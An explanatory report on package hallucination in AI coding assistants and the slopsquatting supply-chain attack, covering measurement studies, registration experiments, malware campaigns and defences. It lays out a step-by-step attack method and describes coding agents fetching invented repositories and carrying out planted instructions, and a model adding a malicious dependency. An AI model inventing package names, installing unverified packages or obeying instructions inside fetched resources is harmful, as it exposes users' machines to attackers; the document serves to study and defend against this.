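# Package hallucination in AI coding assistants and the slopsquatting supply-chain risk

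## How an invented package name becomes an attack

Package hallucination is an error in which an AI model names a software package that does not exist. It can happen when people ask a coding assistant such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot to write a program or recommend a package. On its own, the error causes a failed command and a minute's confusion. It becomes dangerous when someone who knows that a model tends to invent a particular name registers that name, puts malicious code behind it and waits for people to follow the model's advice. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. They have measured fairly well how often models invent names, but it is much harder to say how often attackers have gained anything from it.

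### Packages, registries and install-time code

A package is a bundle of reusable code that a developer installs by name with one command. Few programmers write their own code to connect to a database when someone has already published some, so most projects use many packages. Developers don't choose all of these themselves, because installing a package can also install others it needs, called its dependencies. Packages come from public collections called registries. The two largest are PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript, and the usual commands are "pip install" and "npm install" followed by the package's name.

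Anyone can publish a package on PyPI or npm. PyPI's naming policy, *Name Retention*, invites every user to upload. Publishing on npm takes an account, two-factor authentication or a suitable access token, and a single command, according to npm's *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages*. Names generally go to whoever claims them first. Under PyPI's policy, if someone else has already registered the name of a project that exists elsewhere, the project's owner is not entitled to the name just because the project is better known.

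Registries restrict which packages can be published, but these limits do little against this attack. PyPI's maintainers block some names in advance for security reasons, and they remove malware and empty packages that only occupy a name. npm refuses a new name that differs from an existing one only in punctuation. For example, npm's *New Package Moniker rules* rule out reactnative because react-native exists. But an invented name may not be close enough to any existing name to fail this check. Registering names in bulk also takes little effort. Phylum's *A PyPI typosquatting campaign post mortem* describes an unsophisticated actor who put about 900 malicious packages on PyPI over two days, with roughly an hour of work.

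A malicious package can do harm during installation, before the developer uses it. Some packages must be compiled or otherwise prepared on the user's machine, so the install command may run code written by the package's author. *Secure installs*, part of the official documentation for Python's installer, pip, warns that by default installation "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* explains that pip unpacks a wheel, which is a ready-built package, without running its code. A source distribution, which pip has to build first, can run any code its author chooses. The attacker decides which format to publish, and even installing a wheel can run malicious code if one of its dependencies is a source distribution.

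npm was at least as permissive until recently. A package could declare scripts to run before, during and after installation, and npm ran them without asking. Version 12, which came out in July 2026, changed the default: according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), scripts from dependencies now run only if the developer has explicitly allowed them. That is a real improvement for those who have upgraded, but code in a package also runs when a program imports it, and people who install a package usually mean to import it. A month after the change, Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reported that a single campaign had put nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. They infected a machine on import and needed no install script.

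### The attack step by step

A language model produces a package name the way it produces any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. Unless the assistant has a separate tool for looking up names, it does not check them against the package registry. The predicted name often belongs to a real package, but sometimes it only looks right. An attacker can use such a name to spread malware.

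1. The attacker puts ordinary programming questions to a model, in bulk, and extracts the package names from the answers, for instance by searching for the install command.
2. The attacker checks each name against the registry and keeps those that have no entry. Names that come back when the attacker repeats the question are the most useful.
3. The attacker registers one of these names and publishes malicious code under it, perhaps with plausible documentation and some functions that really work.
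4. Later, a user with no connection to the attacker asks a similar question, and the model gives the same name.
5. The user runs the install command, and the attacker's code runs with it, or else when the program first imports the package.

*Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) describes essentially this sequence and likens it to phishing, since an attempt costs almost nothing and a success can do a lot of damage. (All 16 models tested invented package names, about one name in five on average.) The third step also removes the user's only warning that something is wrong with the answer, because the install command, which fails while the name is unregistered, succeeds once the attacker registers it.

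The user in the last two steps may be a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands itself, including install commands. In that case, a person may not read the package's name before it is installed. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes researchers who squatted on hallucinated names and got code to run through popular AI assistants.

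The attack requires very little of the attacker, who can query the model like any other customer, without access to its parameters, its training data or the company's servers. Even querying may be unnecessary, because academic studies have published invented names, as Andrew Nesbitt, a developer who works on data about open-source packages, points out. The attacker does not need the victim's password or email address either, because the victim gets the name from the model and may trust it for that reason. The attacker also does not have to break into or imitate an existing package. However, the attacker cannot control who is targeted or when. For the attack to work, the model has to repeat the name to another user, and that user has to install the package without checking it carefully, all before the registry takes it down.

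According to SLSA (2024), a software supply-chain security project, many package managers identify packages by name alone. Two attacks older than slopsquatting exploit the same weakness. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a near-misspelling of a real package's name to catch typing errors. In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a package on a public registry under the same name as a company's private package, so that the company's tools fetch the public copy by mistake. Security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed in 2021 that this had worked against more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft.

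The differences mainly affect detection and the attacker's effort. A defender can look for typosquats by comparing new names with popular ones, but a name that a model invented may not resemble any popular name. Birsan had to search leaked files and error messages for private package names, one company at a time. Nesbitt suggests that a model trained on leaked code could spare an attacker this search by recommending a company's private package names to the company's own developers, but calls the idea speculative and knows of no case.

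### The 2021 Codex assessment

OpenAI studied a related problem in 2021, two years before large numbers of people were asking ChatGPT for packages. Its researchers tested whether Codex, its code-writing model, would suggest vulnerable, malicious or typosquatted packages, and discussed this briefly in an appendix to the paper that introduced the model, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They judged the likelihood of a vulnerable or malicious suggestion to be "low in aggregate".

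They did find exceptions. When they typed the beginning of a misspelled name that had belonged to a typosquatted package since removed from PyPI, Codex completed the misspelling. It also suggested a typosquatted package when the prompt asked for that package specifically. They concluded that Codex does not correct human spelling mistakes in package names, and that this could help typosquatters.

The passage covers only bad packages that somebody had already published, not names that the model invents, so "low" is not an early estimate of the slopsquatting risk. The paper's assumptions about users are also dated. In discussing which packages Codex favours, it argued that the effects might be small as long as people mostly imported packages they knew, and that users would probably have to start typing a name before the model could finish it. It added that this might change, and that people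 might come to ask the model for a package where they would once have searched the web.

### Lanyado's 2023 study

By 2023 many developers were doing just that. In June, Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the security company Vulcan Cyber, described the attack itself and tested it. *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* (Lanyado, 2023) starts with popular questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask each other for help. Lanyado collected the first 100 questions on each of more than 40 subjects and kept only those that asked how to do something, since such questions invite a package as an answer.

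Lanyado's team then used a program to send the questions to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, through its API. After each answer, they asked for more packages that would do the same job. The team searched the saved conversations for install commands, pulled out the package names and checked whether each one existed.

| Language | Questions | Questions that drew at least one unpublished package | Unpublished packages in total |
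|---|---|---|---|
| Node.js (JavaScript, npm) | 201 | more than 40 | more than 50 |
| Python (PyPI) | 227 | more than 80 | more than 100 |

About a fifth of the Node.js questions and over a third of the Python ones produced a package name that an attacker might register. These figures are a better measure of what an attacker could collect than of an ordinary user's risk, because Lanyado designed the test to find as many missing names as possible in a short time. The follow-up question pushed the model past the obvious packages, where it was more likely to make mistakes. Some of the names may not have been invented. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, and Lanyado acknowledged that the model could have been reproducing the names of packages that had since disappeared.

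The two rows add up to 428 questions, but in a March 2024 follow-up post, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado recalls 457, with an invented package for almost 30% of them. Neither post explains the 29-question difference, but it hardly changes the percentage, since 120 out of 428 is 28%.

The 2024 post adds that an invented name is useful only to an attacker who can claim it, a limit that did not come up in the first study because it covered only npm and PyPI. Go has no central registry, and its packages sit at addresses on sites such as GitHub, so many of the invented Go names pointed to accounts or domains that somebody else already held. The registry for Microsoft's .NET reserves certain prefixes, and many of the invented .NET names began with one of them.

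The worked example in the 2023 post uses ArangoDB, a real database. A Node.js program needs a client package to talk to it, and *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* notes that the official one is called arangojs. Playing the attacker, Lanyado's team asked GPT-3.5 how to integrate ArangoDB with Node.js and asked for the answer as an install command. In reply to a second question, the model suggested installing arangodb. That is an easy guess because it is the name of the database, but npm had no package called that at the time.

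The team published a package named arangodb. It contained a short program and an instruction to run that program before installation, using the kind of script that npm 12 now blocks by default. Then, acting as the victim, the team asked the model a similar question in a new conversation, and it again recommended arangodb. This time the install command worked. The program ran and sent the machine's hostname, the package's name, and the full path of the directory containing the program to a server standing in for the attacker's. This did no damage, but the program could as easily have looked for passwords.

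This demonstrates the mechanism convincingly, since the same invented name came back in a separate conversation, the registry accepted it, and the code ran. Because the team acted as both attacker and victim, the demonstration could not show whether strangers would install such a package. Lanyado went on to test that with another invented name, huggingface-cli.

### The word "slopsquatting"

Lanyado called the technique "AI package hallucination", a phrase that covers both the model's error and the attack. The attack got its own name, "slopsquatting", in April 2025. By Nesbitt's account, the word came out of a conversation with Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit that provides PyPI. Nesbitt remarked that the attack needed a good name, Larson suggested "slopsquatting", and Nesbitt posted it on Mastodon, where it caught on. The post, which Willison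 (2025) reproduced on 12 April, credits Larson and describes slopsquatting as "the AI brother of typosquatting". Cimpanu (2025) explained in *AI slopsquatting... it's coming!* that the first half of the word comes from "AI slop", a dismissive term for low-quality machine-generated material.

When a registry logs requests for packages it does not have, the logs show which missing names people are trying to install, and therefore which invented names would be most worth registering. The registry could use these logs to spot likely targets early, but an attacker who obtained them could skip the first two steps of the attack. Nesbitt has heard such logs described as "toxic waste".

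## How often models invent package names

Without a registry's logs, researchers have to look for invented names as an attacker would, by prompting models in bulk. They report rates from about 2% to over 60%, which vary partly because of the models and partly because of how the names are counted. The rate per mention is the share of all package names a model gives that are invented. The rate per response is the share of a model's answers that contain at least one invented name.

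### The 2024 experiments

In March 2024 Lanyado, who had moved to the startup Lasso Security, repeated the 2023 test on a larger scale. Lanyado asked four models 47,803 "how to" questions about Python, Node.js, Go, .NET and Ruby, with a standard instruction to say so when they did not know an answer. Lanyado then chose 20 questions that had produced an invented package on the first attempt and asked every model each one 100 times to see whether the same name recurred.

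| Model | Invented packages | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24.2% | 19.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 64.5% | 14% |
| Cohere Coral | 29.1% | 24.2% |

The four models had 215 invented names in common. Lanyado does not say what the main percentages measure. They are probably shares of questions, as in the 2023 result, which would mean that Gemini Pro gave an invented package for nearly two in three questions. All four models invented many names for Go and .NET, but an attacker can claim only some of those.

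The one-in-five average mentioned earlier comes from the largest study so far, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024). Sixteen models wrote Python, and 14 of them also wrote JavaScript. About half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions from 240 subject tags. For the rest, another model wrote a programming task from the description of each of the 5,000 most downloaded packages in each registry. Each model generated 19,200 code samples per language, for a total of 576,000.

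Extracting package names from code is harder than it sounds. An import statement names a module, and a module's name need not match the name of the package that contains it. The team therefore collected names in three ways:

- They searched for install commands, which the models had volunteered in 7% of the output.
- They gave each piece of code back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages it needed.
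- They repeated the original question and asked which packages would be useful for solving it.

The researchers checked the results against complete lists of the packages on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024. If somebody had registered an invented name by then, it counted as real, so they regard their rates as a lower bound.

Most of the names came from a direct request for a list. The third method's instructions also required the answer to begin with a package name, so a model could not reply that the task needed no package. This may have raised the rates, but there is little sign of it for the commercial models in Python. GPT-4 invented 4.05% of its Python package names across all three methods, and 4.04% of those in install commands it wrote without being asked.

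The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct names. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, had an average hallucination rate of 5.2%, compared with 21.7% for the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates (3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript), and CodeLlama 7B had the highest (26% and 36%).

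The gap between 5.2% and 21.7% is weak evidence that openness itself affects how often models invent package names. Most of the open-weight models had 34 billion parameters or fewer, and the team ran them in a compressed form that suits ordinary hardware. OpenAI has not published the size of its models, but they were almost certainly much larger.

### Which inventions come back

An attacker needs invented names that a model will repeat, so it matters whether the names are random. Spracklen and colleagues tested this in four of the models, using only Python. They first varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Every model invented more names at higher temperatures. For the two OpenAI models, the increase was slight between 0 and 1, where most services operate, and steep above 1. At the maximum of 2, the rate reached 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4 Turbo.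 The open-weight models allow temperatures up to 5, and near that limit they invented more names than they got right.

In many cases, the invented name appears to be the model's most probable prediction, not an unlucky draw from the improbable ones. Cutting off the improbable predictions should remove unlucky draws, but when the team tried several settings that do this, the rate of invented names rose slightly.

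To test whether invented names recur, the team took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. The same name came back more than once in 58% of cases, including 43% in which it came back every time. In 39% it never came back. A name that has appeared twice for the same prompt is therefore much more likely to appear again than one that has appeared once, which makes it more useful to an attacker.

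These figures are far higher than Lanyado's repetition rates of 14% to 24%, and neither study describes its methods fully enough to explain why. One possible reason is temperature. Spracklen and colleagues asked for package lists at a temperature of 0.01 in their main experiment, which makes a model answer almost identically each time. If they kept that setting for the reruns, ordinary users would see less repetition than 43%. Another possible reason is that Lanyado put each question to all four models, apparently including ones that had not made the original mistake.

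Different models usually invent different package names. Of the distinct invented names, 81% each came from only one of the 16 models, even though the 16 included several versions of the same model family. An attacker who picks a name from one model's answers will therefore mostly reach that model's users, unless it is one of the few names that several models invent.

### What the names look like

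The checks that registries already use against typosquatting could catch invented names that are misspellings of real ones. Spracklen and colleagues took 76,489 distinct invented Python names and counted the single-character changes needed to turn each into the nearest real name. The distance was one or two changes for 13.4% of the names, three to five for 37.9%, and six or more for 48.6%.

Edit distance does not distinguish between typos, blends of real names and pure inventions, although press accounts have presented these bands as the shares of each. Lanyado's example arangodb is two changes away from the real arangojs but is not a typo, and a long name that joins two real ones can be ten changes away from either. The result does show that a search for near-copies of existing names would miss most of the invented names.

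Old training data explains very few of the invented names. Lanyado suggested in 2023 that some of the missing packages might once have existed, but when Spracklen and colleagues checked 12,871 packages that had disappeared from PyPI, only 133 matched invented names, or 0.17% of those names. Confusion between languages explains more. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% belong to real JavaScript packages on npm, which the model recalled but offered for the wrong language. Eight other registries together account for less than 1%.

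All 16 models invented more package names when the prompt concerned a question or package that had become popular in the previous year, as expected given that their training data stops at a fixed date. Models that drew on a wider range of packages also tended to invent more names.

### The 2026 figures

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports the newest measurements. Churilov ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026, collected 199,840 answers, and took package names from the install commands and import statements in them, without asking the models for lists. In November, he checked the names against the live registries and counted a name as invented only if the package had not existed when the model gave it. The rates of invented names were 3.6% to 5.0% per mention and 2.2% to 3.4% per response.

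Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 1,098 invented names, which made up 3.63% of its package mentions but appeared in 2.34% of its 39,969 answers, or about 935. The rate per response is lower because many answers named no package. The model must have mentioned about 30,000 packages in total, or less than one per answer on average. In the 2024 study, each sample yielded almost four names, so the rate per response would normally be higher than the rate per mention.

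The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention, at 5.02%, but the lowest per response, at 2.15%. It refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, which lowered its per-response rate because those responses could not contain an invented package.

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models invent package names about as often as the commercial models of 2024 did. That is true of the overall rates, but the rates for the two languages have moved in different directions.

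| Model | Tested in | Python, per mention | JavaScript, per mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024 | 3.59% | 4.00% |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 4.05% | 5.29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2024 | 5.76% | 8.65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2026 | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2026 | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2026 | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 5.95% | 2.67% |

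Every 2026 model invented package names less often in JavaScript than any commercial model of 2024, but none matched GPT-4 in Python. All five 2026 models do worse in Python than in JavaScript, which reverses the earlier pattern. Churilov suggests that Python's more varied naming habits give a model more ways to form a plausible wrong name. The studies also collected names differently, which may explain part of the change. Churilov counts import statements, and a module's name can differ from its package's name. A table of about 1,157 common module names removes most of the resulting false alarms, but an unusual module with a differently named package still counts as an invention.

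The gap between open-weight and commercial models has disappeared in these figures, but they include only one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2. It has 671 billion parameters, far more than the models people normally run on their own machines. Churilov warns that smaller models still in use may invent names as often as they did in 2024. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates look too low.

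The five models had 104 invented names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An attacker who registered even one of them could reach users of four companies' models. Just over half differ by one character from the name of a registered package, so checks for near-misspellings should work better on the shared names than on invented names in general. Some of the names are not open to attackers, such as four npm names with a prefix that belongs to an existing organization.

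Readers may still come across figures from the paper's first three versions, which gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% per mention and 127 shared names, 53 of which an outsider could register. Churilov replaced these figures in November 2026 after finding two main faults. The earlier versions relied on package lists from 2025, so they counted packages published later as inventions. They also counted module names as package names. For example, a correct program that uses the image library Pillow imports a module called PIL. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections removed 296 of 1,394 supposed inventions, 189 of which were module names. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth. Churilov has not produced a new estimate of how many shared names an outsider could register.

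Companies have released stronger models since April. The reference list of *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a paper on coding agents, dates OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra to September. The experiments described here cover neither model, so the 2026 rates are best read as figures for last spring's models. The rates also exclude coding agents that can look up packages before answering.

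### Whether the 2024 studies disagree

Spracklen and colleagues wrote that Lanyado's rates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were four to six times higher than their own, but they swapped Lanyado's two figures, giving GPT-3.5 the 24.2% that belongs to GPT-4. Correcting the swap makes little difference, since Lanyado's rate is 3.9 times theirs for GPT-3.5 and 6.0 times theirs for GPT-4.

More importantly, they compared a rate per mention with what was probably a rate per question. Their Python counts allow a rough conversion. GPT-3.5 gave 4,387 invented names in 19,200 samples. If no sample had more than one, 22.8% of samples had an invented name, which is close to Lanyado's 22.2%. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 15.5%, against Lanyado's 24.2%. Both results are upper limits, because some samples will have contained several invented names or the same one more than once.

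The unit could therefore explain much of the difference, though not all of it for GPT-4. The questions may explain some of the rest, since Lanyado again chose ones that invite a package, and included Go and .NET. Neither study is good evidence that the other's rates are wrong.

### Prompts that already contain a false name

In the experiments described so far, the model invented the false name. A user may also supply one, perhaps from another assistant's answer or faulty documentation, and ask for help using it. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil, many of them because the package did not exist. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched human grades in 94% of a sample of 138.

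When asked for help with a nonexistent package, the models wrote code for it 94% of the time for npm packages and 63% of the time for PyPI packages. These figures include answers that first warned that the package might not exist. Sixteen of the 17 models failed when asked about an npm package that would load settings from a file. DeepSeek V3.2 answered with an install command, several examples and a security tip.

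Results for DeepSeek V3.2 depend heavily on the prompt. Churilov found that when the model chose package names itself, it invented 2.9% of the JavaScript packages it mentioned. Dasu and colleagues gave it 22 requests that each named a nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package, and it accepted all 22. This second result measures how well the model catches a false name the user already has, not how often users encounter invented packages. DeepSeek may have changed the model behind its service around the time of Churilov's test, so the two studies may not have tested exactly the same model.

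Larger models were only a little better at rejecting false names. Those with at least 80 billion parameters still accepted 85% of the false JavaScript and Rust names, compared with 100% for the smallest models. Across all the impossible requests, models failed about 21 percentage points more often when the task was worded like routine documentation work than when it was worded like a casual or learner's question.

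*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found a similar pattern in coding models that run on a user's own computer. The models' rates were 0% to 10% for routine Python tasks and 40% to 73% for prompts designed to trigger hallucinations. Half of the flagged names were existing packages that looked like poor imitations of well-known ones, so these rates are not directly comparable with the others.

Models handle misspelled package names much better than well-formed false ones. When Dasu and colleagues misspelled the name of a real package, the models accepted the misspelled name only 14% of the time. They usually identified the package the user meant, whereas a well-formed false name contained no misspelling to correct.

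## What happened when invented names were registered

Prompting experiments show which names models invent, but finding out whether anyone installs them requires registering a name and counting the downloads. Researchers who did this with harmless packages recorded between a few downloads a day and tens of thousands in three months. Unknown parties have registered about 1% of the names in one large sample, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Security companies have also described larger malware campaigns as slopsquatting, but they have not shown that models invented the names or that any victim was following a model's advice.

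### Harmless packages under invented names

During the 2024 study, Lanyado noticed that models recommended a Python package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, distributes its actual command-line tool in a package called huggingface_hub, as Durnas explains in *What is Slopsquatting?*. Lanyado uploaded an empty package to PyPI under the invented name. Automated scanners download new packages, so Lanyado also uploaded a dummy package with a meaningless name to see how many downloads scanners alone would produce.

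In three months, huggingface-cli received more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered authentic, although the figure is 15,000 in another account of the test. Lanyado then searched GitHub and found that several large companies used or recommended the package. For example, the README, or introductory page, of a research project at Alibaba included instructions to install it.

These downloads show demand for a package that did not exist, but not how much of it came from models. The real tool's command was also called huggingface-cli, so someone who had seen the command in a tutorial could easily guess the package name. Others may have followed the Alibaba README, and Lanyado does not say where its author got the name. Automated systems also reinstall packages repeatedly, so 30,000 downloads can come from far fewer users. Comparison with the dummy package cannot separate these causes,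 because nobody would guess a meaningless name. A better control would be a name that people are likely to guess but that models do not suggest.

*npx Confusion*, by Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido, describes something close to that control. Eriksen searched the documentation and scripts of npm packages for npx commands that used unregistered package names. The npx tool downloads a package and runs it in one step. Aikido claimed 14 of these names in July 2025 and had 128 by January 2026. Together they were downloaded 121,539 times in seven months.

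Three names accounted for 79% of the total. The most popular, openapi-generator-cli, had 48,356 downloads. The real package has the same name with an organization's prefix. Eriksen found these names in existing documentation and scripts, not by asking a model. Models may have written some of that text or repeated its mistakes, but a plausible name can attract tens of thousands of downloads for reasons that need not involve a model.

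Eriksen's search also turned up react-codeshift, which has a much clearer link to a language model. The name blends two real tools for rewriting code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces the name to a single change to a public GitHub repository on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 "skills", which are text files of instructions for coding agents. A language model had written them, apparently without human review, and at least two included an instruction to run react-codeshift with npx.

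The name then spread unintentionally as developers copied the whole repository, as is normal on GitHub, including the two files. About 100 copies kept one of the files in its original place. One user put it in more than 30 of their own repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. When Eriksen claimed the name on 14 January 2026, it was in 237 repositories, none of them a major project.

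Nearly all of these copies come from one mistake, so they are weak evidence of how often models invent this name. They do show that an attacker may not need a model to keep repeating a name, because a single error is enough once people save the model's output in files that agents reuse.

Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on its first day, mostly from scanners, and then one to four a day for the next five days. Downloads of an unwanted package normally stop after the first day, so Eriksen attributes the later ones to agents following the skill files. That is plausible, but download counts don't show whether an agent or a person ran the command. The package had far fewer downloads than huggingface-cli.

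### Registrations by unknown parties

Lanyado and Eriksen each tested a name that caught their attention. Churilov instead checked all 2,282 package names that five models invented in April 2026. By 7 November, somebody had registered 25 of them, or about 1%.

Churilov was able to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them because one list was published by mistake. The list, which contained the names that all five models had invented, went online on 30 April and stayed there for six months. Before checking the registries, Churilov wrote down a plan to compare the 104 names in the corrected version of this group with 128 similar names that had stayed private, each invented by exactly four of the five models.

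The main comparison used only names of similar length that models generated about equally often. None of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of publication on the registration rate runs from a fall of 6.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.5. Across the whole sample, the rates were almost identical, at 1 of 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones.

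This is weak evidence that publishing such names is safe. With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. Few attackers may have known about the list, since the archive containing it had only 20 downloads. A widely publicized list might have a different effect.

It is also unclear how many of the 25 registrations were attacks. One was an npm package that contained malware, and npm removed it. Another was an empty placeholder whose publisher described it as a name reservation. A third, the only published name on the list, was also an empty package. The other 22 packages contained files that Churilov did not inspect. Developers regularly publish new packages, and some will pick a name without knowing that a model has invented it. To find out whether invented names attract more registrations, Churilov would have needed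 a comparison group of plausible names that no model had suggested.

The models also suggested at least 23 names that malware had used before the experiment, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. Those packages were not necessarily slopsquatting attacks, because the attackers may have chosen the names to catch typing errors, and the models may have learned them from the packages or from text about them.

Some of the packages may not have been criminal. OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious packages, estimates that bug bounty researchers, who earn rewards for finding security flaws, were responsible for 25% to 41% of the new malware entries from October 2024 to January 2025 in the database Churilov used. npm now holds the 13 names itself, so attackers cannot reuse them, but models may keep recommending a name long after a registry has removed the malware behind it.

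Cost is unlikely to deter attackers. Churilov puts the cost of collecting names from all five models at about $1,160, and registering them is free. The 39,969 answers from DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for only $11 of that and contained 1,251 mentions of nonexistent packages.

### Malware campaigns described as slopsquatting

Researchers could check whether a malware campaign is slopsquatting by asking models to recommend packages and seeing whether the campaign's package names come up. A victim who installed one of the packages because a model had recommended it would be stronger evidence. The best-known reports contain neither kind of evidence.

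Loupia reported the largest campaign, on npm, in August 2026. The first-hand account, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, lists 788 packages, all of which install malware that steals data and gives the attacker remote control of the machine. Despite the title, the researchers write only that the names "appear" to be either slopsquatted or randomly generated. The Hacker News (2026) quoted this wording, but Loupia's headline presented the use of AI hallucinations as fact.

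OpenSourceMalware does not describe any test with a model or name any victim. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* suggests a simpler explanation for the names. The attacker seems to have generated them automatically by combining a few set terms, such as "bnpl" ("buy now, pay later"), with other words, which a script can do without relying on a model's mistakes.

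In October 2025, Koi Security made the stronger claim that an attacker had given npm packages names that models hallucinate, and that victims had installed them on the advice of AI. Koi named the campaign PhantomRaven and found 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads in total. The packages looked harmless, but during installation npm fetched further code from the attacker's server, and Koi reported that this code stole passwords and access tokens.

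Koi's evidence for the first claim is that the names look like a model's mistakes. For example, one package was called unused-imports, while the real one is eslint-plugin-unused-imports. A model might well shorten the name like that, but a person might too. As evidence of victims, Koi found other packages that depended on PhantomRaven's, but it does not show that a model had suggested those dependencies.

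Durnas, who also works for Aikido, is more cautious about the same package, which was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas suggests the downloads could come from AI recommendations, existing dependencies or outdated documentation. Durnas thinks slopsquatting is probably happening but acknowledges that Aikido cannot prove why attackers chose such names.

In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026), researchers at the security company Endor Labs, describe 88 more packages by the same author. They call the naming strategy slopsquatting too, but their explanations point to other methods. They think some names relied on developers leaving out an organization's prefix, which is a human error. Others imitated a company's private packages, as in dependency confusion.

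PhantomRaven may not have been a criminal campaign. After Endor Labs published its findings, the packages' author contacted the company and said the aim was to show organizations that they were vulnerable. Misal and Raj now report that no passwords or other secrets appear to have been taken, which contradicts Koi's account. They still object that the packages collected much more information than such a demonstration needs and included no notice that the packages were part of research, and that the author kept switching accounts.

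In *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, Amazon links one group to malicious code in four npm packages. MeriTalk dates the statement to 29 July 2026, and Amazon revised it in August. All four packages already existed, so the attacks were not slopsquatting. In three cases, the attackers had deceived a maintainer to gain access. Amazon mentions slopsquatting separately as an emerging technique but gives no example.

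The clearest case of a model choosing malware involves a package whose name the model did not invent. In *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, Pezo (2026), a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs, describes packages that a group linked to North Korea had published for cryptocurrency developers. They depended on other packages that stole secrets, but they offered useful functions and had persuasive documentation. In February 2026, a code change co-authored by Anthropic's Claude Opus added one of them to a cryptocurrency trading project. Pezo suspects that the attackers wrote the documentation mainly to attract coding agents, which is more direct than waiting for a model to make a mistake.

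### Agents that fetch and run what they name

Coding agents can fetch a resource and run it without a person checking its name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), the research that Kovacs reported, demonstrated this on widely used tools. The attack, which they call HalluSquatting, uses invented names of code repositories and agent skills instead of packages. The resource can contain written instructions for the agent as well as code.

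The researchers first tested six models without any tools. When asked for ten popular repositories created in 2025, the models gave a wrong address 92.4% of the time, compared with 0.9% for five famous repositories from 2018 or earlier. The researchers think the models had seen the older repositories in training but not the newer ones. An attacker could use some of the wrong addresses, because 27% of the answers about recent repositories included an account name that anyone could have registered.

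Error rates were much lower when an assistant searched the web before answering. In one coding assistant, four of the six models searched in most trials, and they gave wrong addresses for recent repositories 1.5% to 8% of the time.

To test the full attack, the researchers registered an invented name and placed test instructions under it. They asked six coding assistants to fetch the real repository. The assistants fetched the false one and carried out the instructions in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the assistant and the type of attack. The researchers also asked three personal assistants to install a skill, and the attack succeeded in 40% to 100% of those trials.

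These rates come from only 10 or 20 trials per setup, and all the tests on coding assistants used the same recent repository, so the rates don't estimate the risk in everyday use. The attack worked on real products, but the researchers played both attacker and victim, as Lanyado had in 2023. They told the affected companies about the results before publishing.

### Whether researchers should register invented names

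Lanyado registered huggingface-cli, but Spracklen and colleagues declined to register any of the names they found. Registering a name is the most direct way to learn whether people try to install it, and it keeps attackers from taking the name. Eriksen describes claiming react-codeshift this way.

However, the people who download such a package have not agreed to take part in an experiment. Even an empty package makes the install command succeed, so people are less likely to correct the command in a README or skill file. Registering names one at a time also cannot protect users from hundreds of thousands of possible invented names, and PyPI removes empty placeholders.

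Churilov registered no names and reported the shared ones privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company. This avoided experimenting on users but left the names available for others to register, and the list leaked the next day. Spracklen and colleagues also registered none of the 205,474 names in their study, so nobody knows how many people have tried to install any of them.

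## Which defences work, and against what

Some defences make a model less likely to invent a package name, and others keep a bad package off the user's machine, wherever its name came from. The most obvious defence, checking that a package exists, does neither reliably. It catches an invented name that nobody has registered, but the install command would fail anyway. Once an attacker registers the name, it passes the check.

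Spracklen and colleagues reject existence checks as a defence for this reason. The checks still have some use, because an assistant that finds that a package does not exist can correct its answer before anyone copies the name into a file that others reuse. The name react-codeshift was copied into such a file.

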